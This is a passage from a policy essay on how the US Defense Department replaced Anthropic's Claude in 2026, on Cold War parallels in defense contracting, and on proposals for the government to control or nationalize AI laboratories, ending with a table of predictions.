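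In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But some of the press reports they cite date from March, before most of the work had moved. Replacing Claude probably took about seven months, during which the United States was fighting Iran. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article, says the military used Claude in that war even after the talks had failed.

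In a 20 November interview also quoted in the repost, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software vulnerabilities. The government may therefore find it harder to ignore a laboratory with an unusual capability than to replace a general-purpose chatbot.

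The department could replace Anthropic because OpenAI, xAI and others were willing to take the work. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, Palantir soon took over the contract. If all the leading laboratories had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to give way. The department depends much more on the laboratories as a group than on any one of them.

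When Intel refused to join the VHSIC program, it lost only the chance to take part. Anthropic had to fight a government ban that could also have cost it civilian customers. Commercial revenue let Anthropic survive the loss of one buyer, but it also meant the government could threaten more than its own purchases.

### Control, dependence and public ownership

Some AI policy researchers expect the government to gain control of the laboratories gradually, a process they call soft nationalization. They think officials will use oversight, contracts and limits on customers, and take ownership only as a last resort. The events of 2026 partly fit this view, since the government used its contracts and export rules to pressure companies that earned most of their money elsewhere. But the Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions, and a court struck down one of the two designations. So far the pressure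 has been intermittent and has not clearly led to lasting control.

Toh and Mullins are more worried about the companies' power over the government. They trace that power to decades of outsourcing, during which the military gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain weapons. Taxpayers funded the Maven system, for example, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in managing the data that military AI relies on, while still buying some commercial technology. Nieburg made a similar argument about the "contract state" in 1966.

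This is consistent with the prediction of gradual control. An agency that lacks the expertise to judge a model may still be able to exclude the company that made it, and may even use such blunt measures more often because it can't supervise the work closely.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, start from the possibility that the companies will fail. They argue that a frontier model costs a great deal to train, loses its value within months and faces free competitors that are almost as good. If investors gave up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government turn the research staff into something like national laboratories and run the computing as a public utility. Galbraith wanted to nationalize firms for a different reason, their dependence on the government.

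In November, investors were still paying more for Anthropic than its offer price. It could yet turn out that models lose their value quickly, and the company's spending commitments leave it exposed if they do. But public ownership would create the dependence that commercial revenue now prevents, because the new laboratory would get most of its money from Congress or one agency, much as RAND did. Schneier and Sanders value this arrangement because it would allow democratic oversight. The history of the federally funded centers suggests that the laboratory would also need a way to protect a director whose research displeased the sponsor.

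Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might be able to seize control of Anthropic, which has not failed, for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was then seeking. There is no sign that officials plan to try this.

A milder form of public support came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. She soon withdrew the word, and Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. He did support government help for building chip factories in the United States, which would benefit OpenAI indirectly. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other laboratories would replace any that failed.

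Sacks claimed that the government depended little on any single laboratory, and the later replacement of Claude supported his claim. His argument would be weaker if several laboratories ran short of money at once, which could happen because they rely on many of the same investors and suppliers. Congress rescued Lockheed in 1971, mostly to protect jobs, after its banks refused to lend more. Anthropic is nowhere near that position, as it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

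### Predictions for AI laboratories

The Cold War cases suggest different predictions for each AI laboratory, depending on how it becomes tied to the government. The table lists the condition for each prediction and whether that condition held in November 2026, as far as outsiders could tell.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Condition it needs | Does the condition hold? | What would count against the prediction |
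|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense revenue | A laboratory accepts military terms it once refused | Defense supplies a large share of its revenue | No for Anthropic | A laboratory with a large defense share keeps refusing |
| Pressure through other customers | A laboratory drops its limits to protect commercial sales | Customers avoid it because of a government ban | Partly; contractors must remove Claude from defense work when told to | Many customers leave, but the laboratory keeps its limits |
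| Buyer dependence | A laboratory wins concessions from the department | No rival can do the same work | Not for general-purpose models; possibly for some cyber work | The department drops a laboratory that has no equal |
| Mission relevance | Research moves toward military problems | Military projects take up scarce staff and computing | Unknown; the contracts allow it | Military work grows for years, but research priorities stay the same |
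| Secrecy | Researchers publish less, and colleagues cannot discuss their work | Research relies on classified data | Unknown; some engineers have clearances | Classified research grows without reducing publication |
| Protection | The department defends a laboratory against regulators or an antitrust suit | The department cannot easily do without that laboratory | Probably not | The department stays out of a case that threatens a supplier it needs |
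| Rescue | The government guarantees a laboratory's debts | Private lenders refuse, and failure would hurt many others | No for Anthropic | Congress lets such a laboratory fail |
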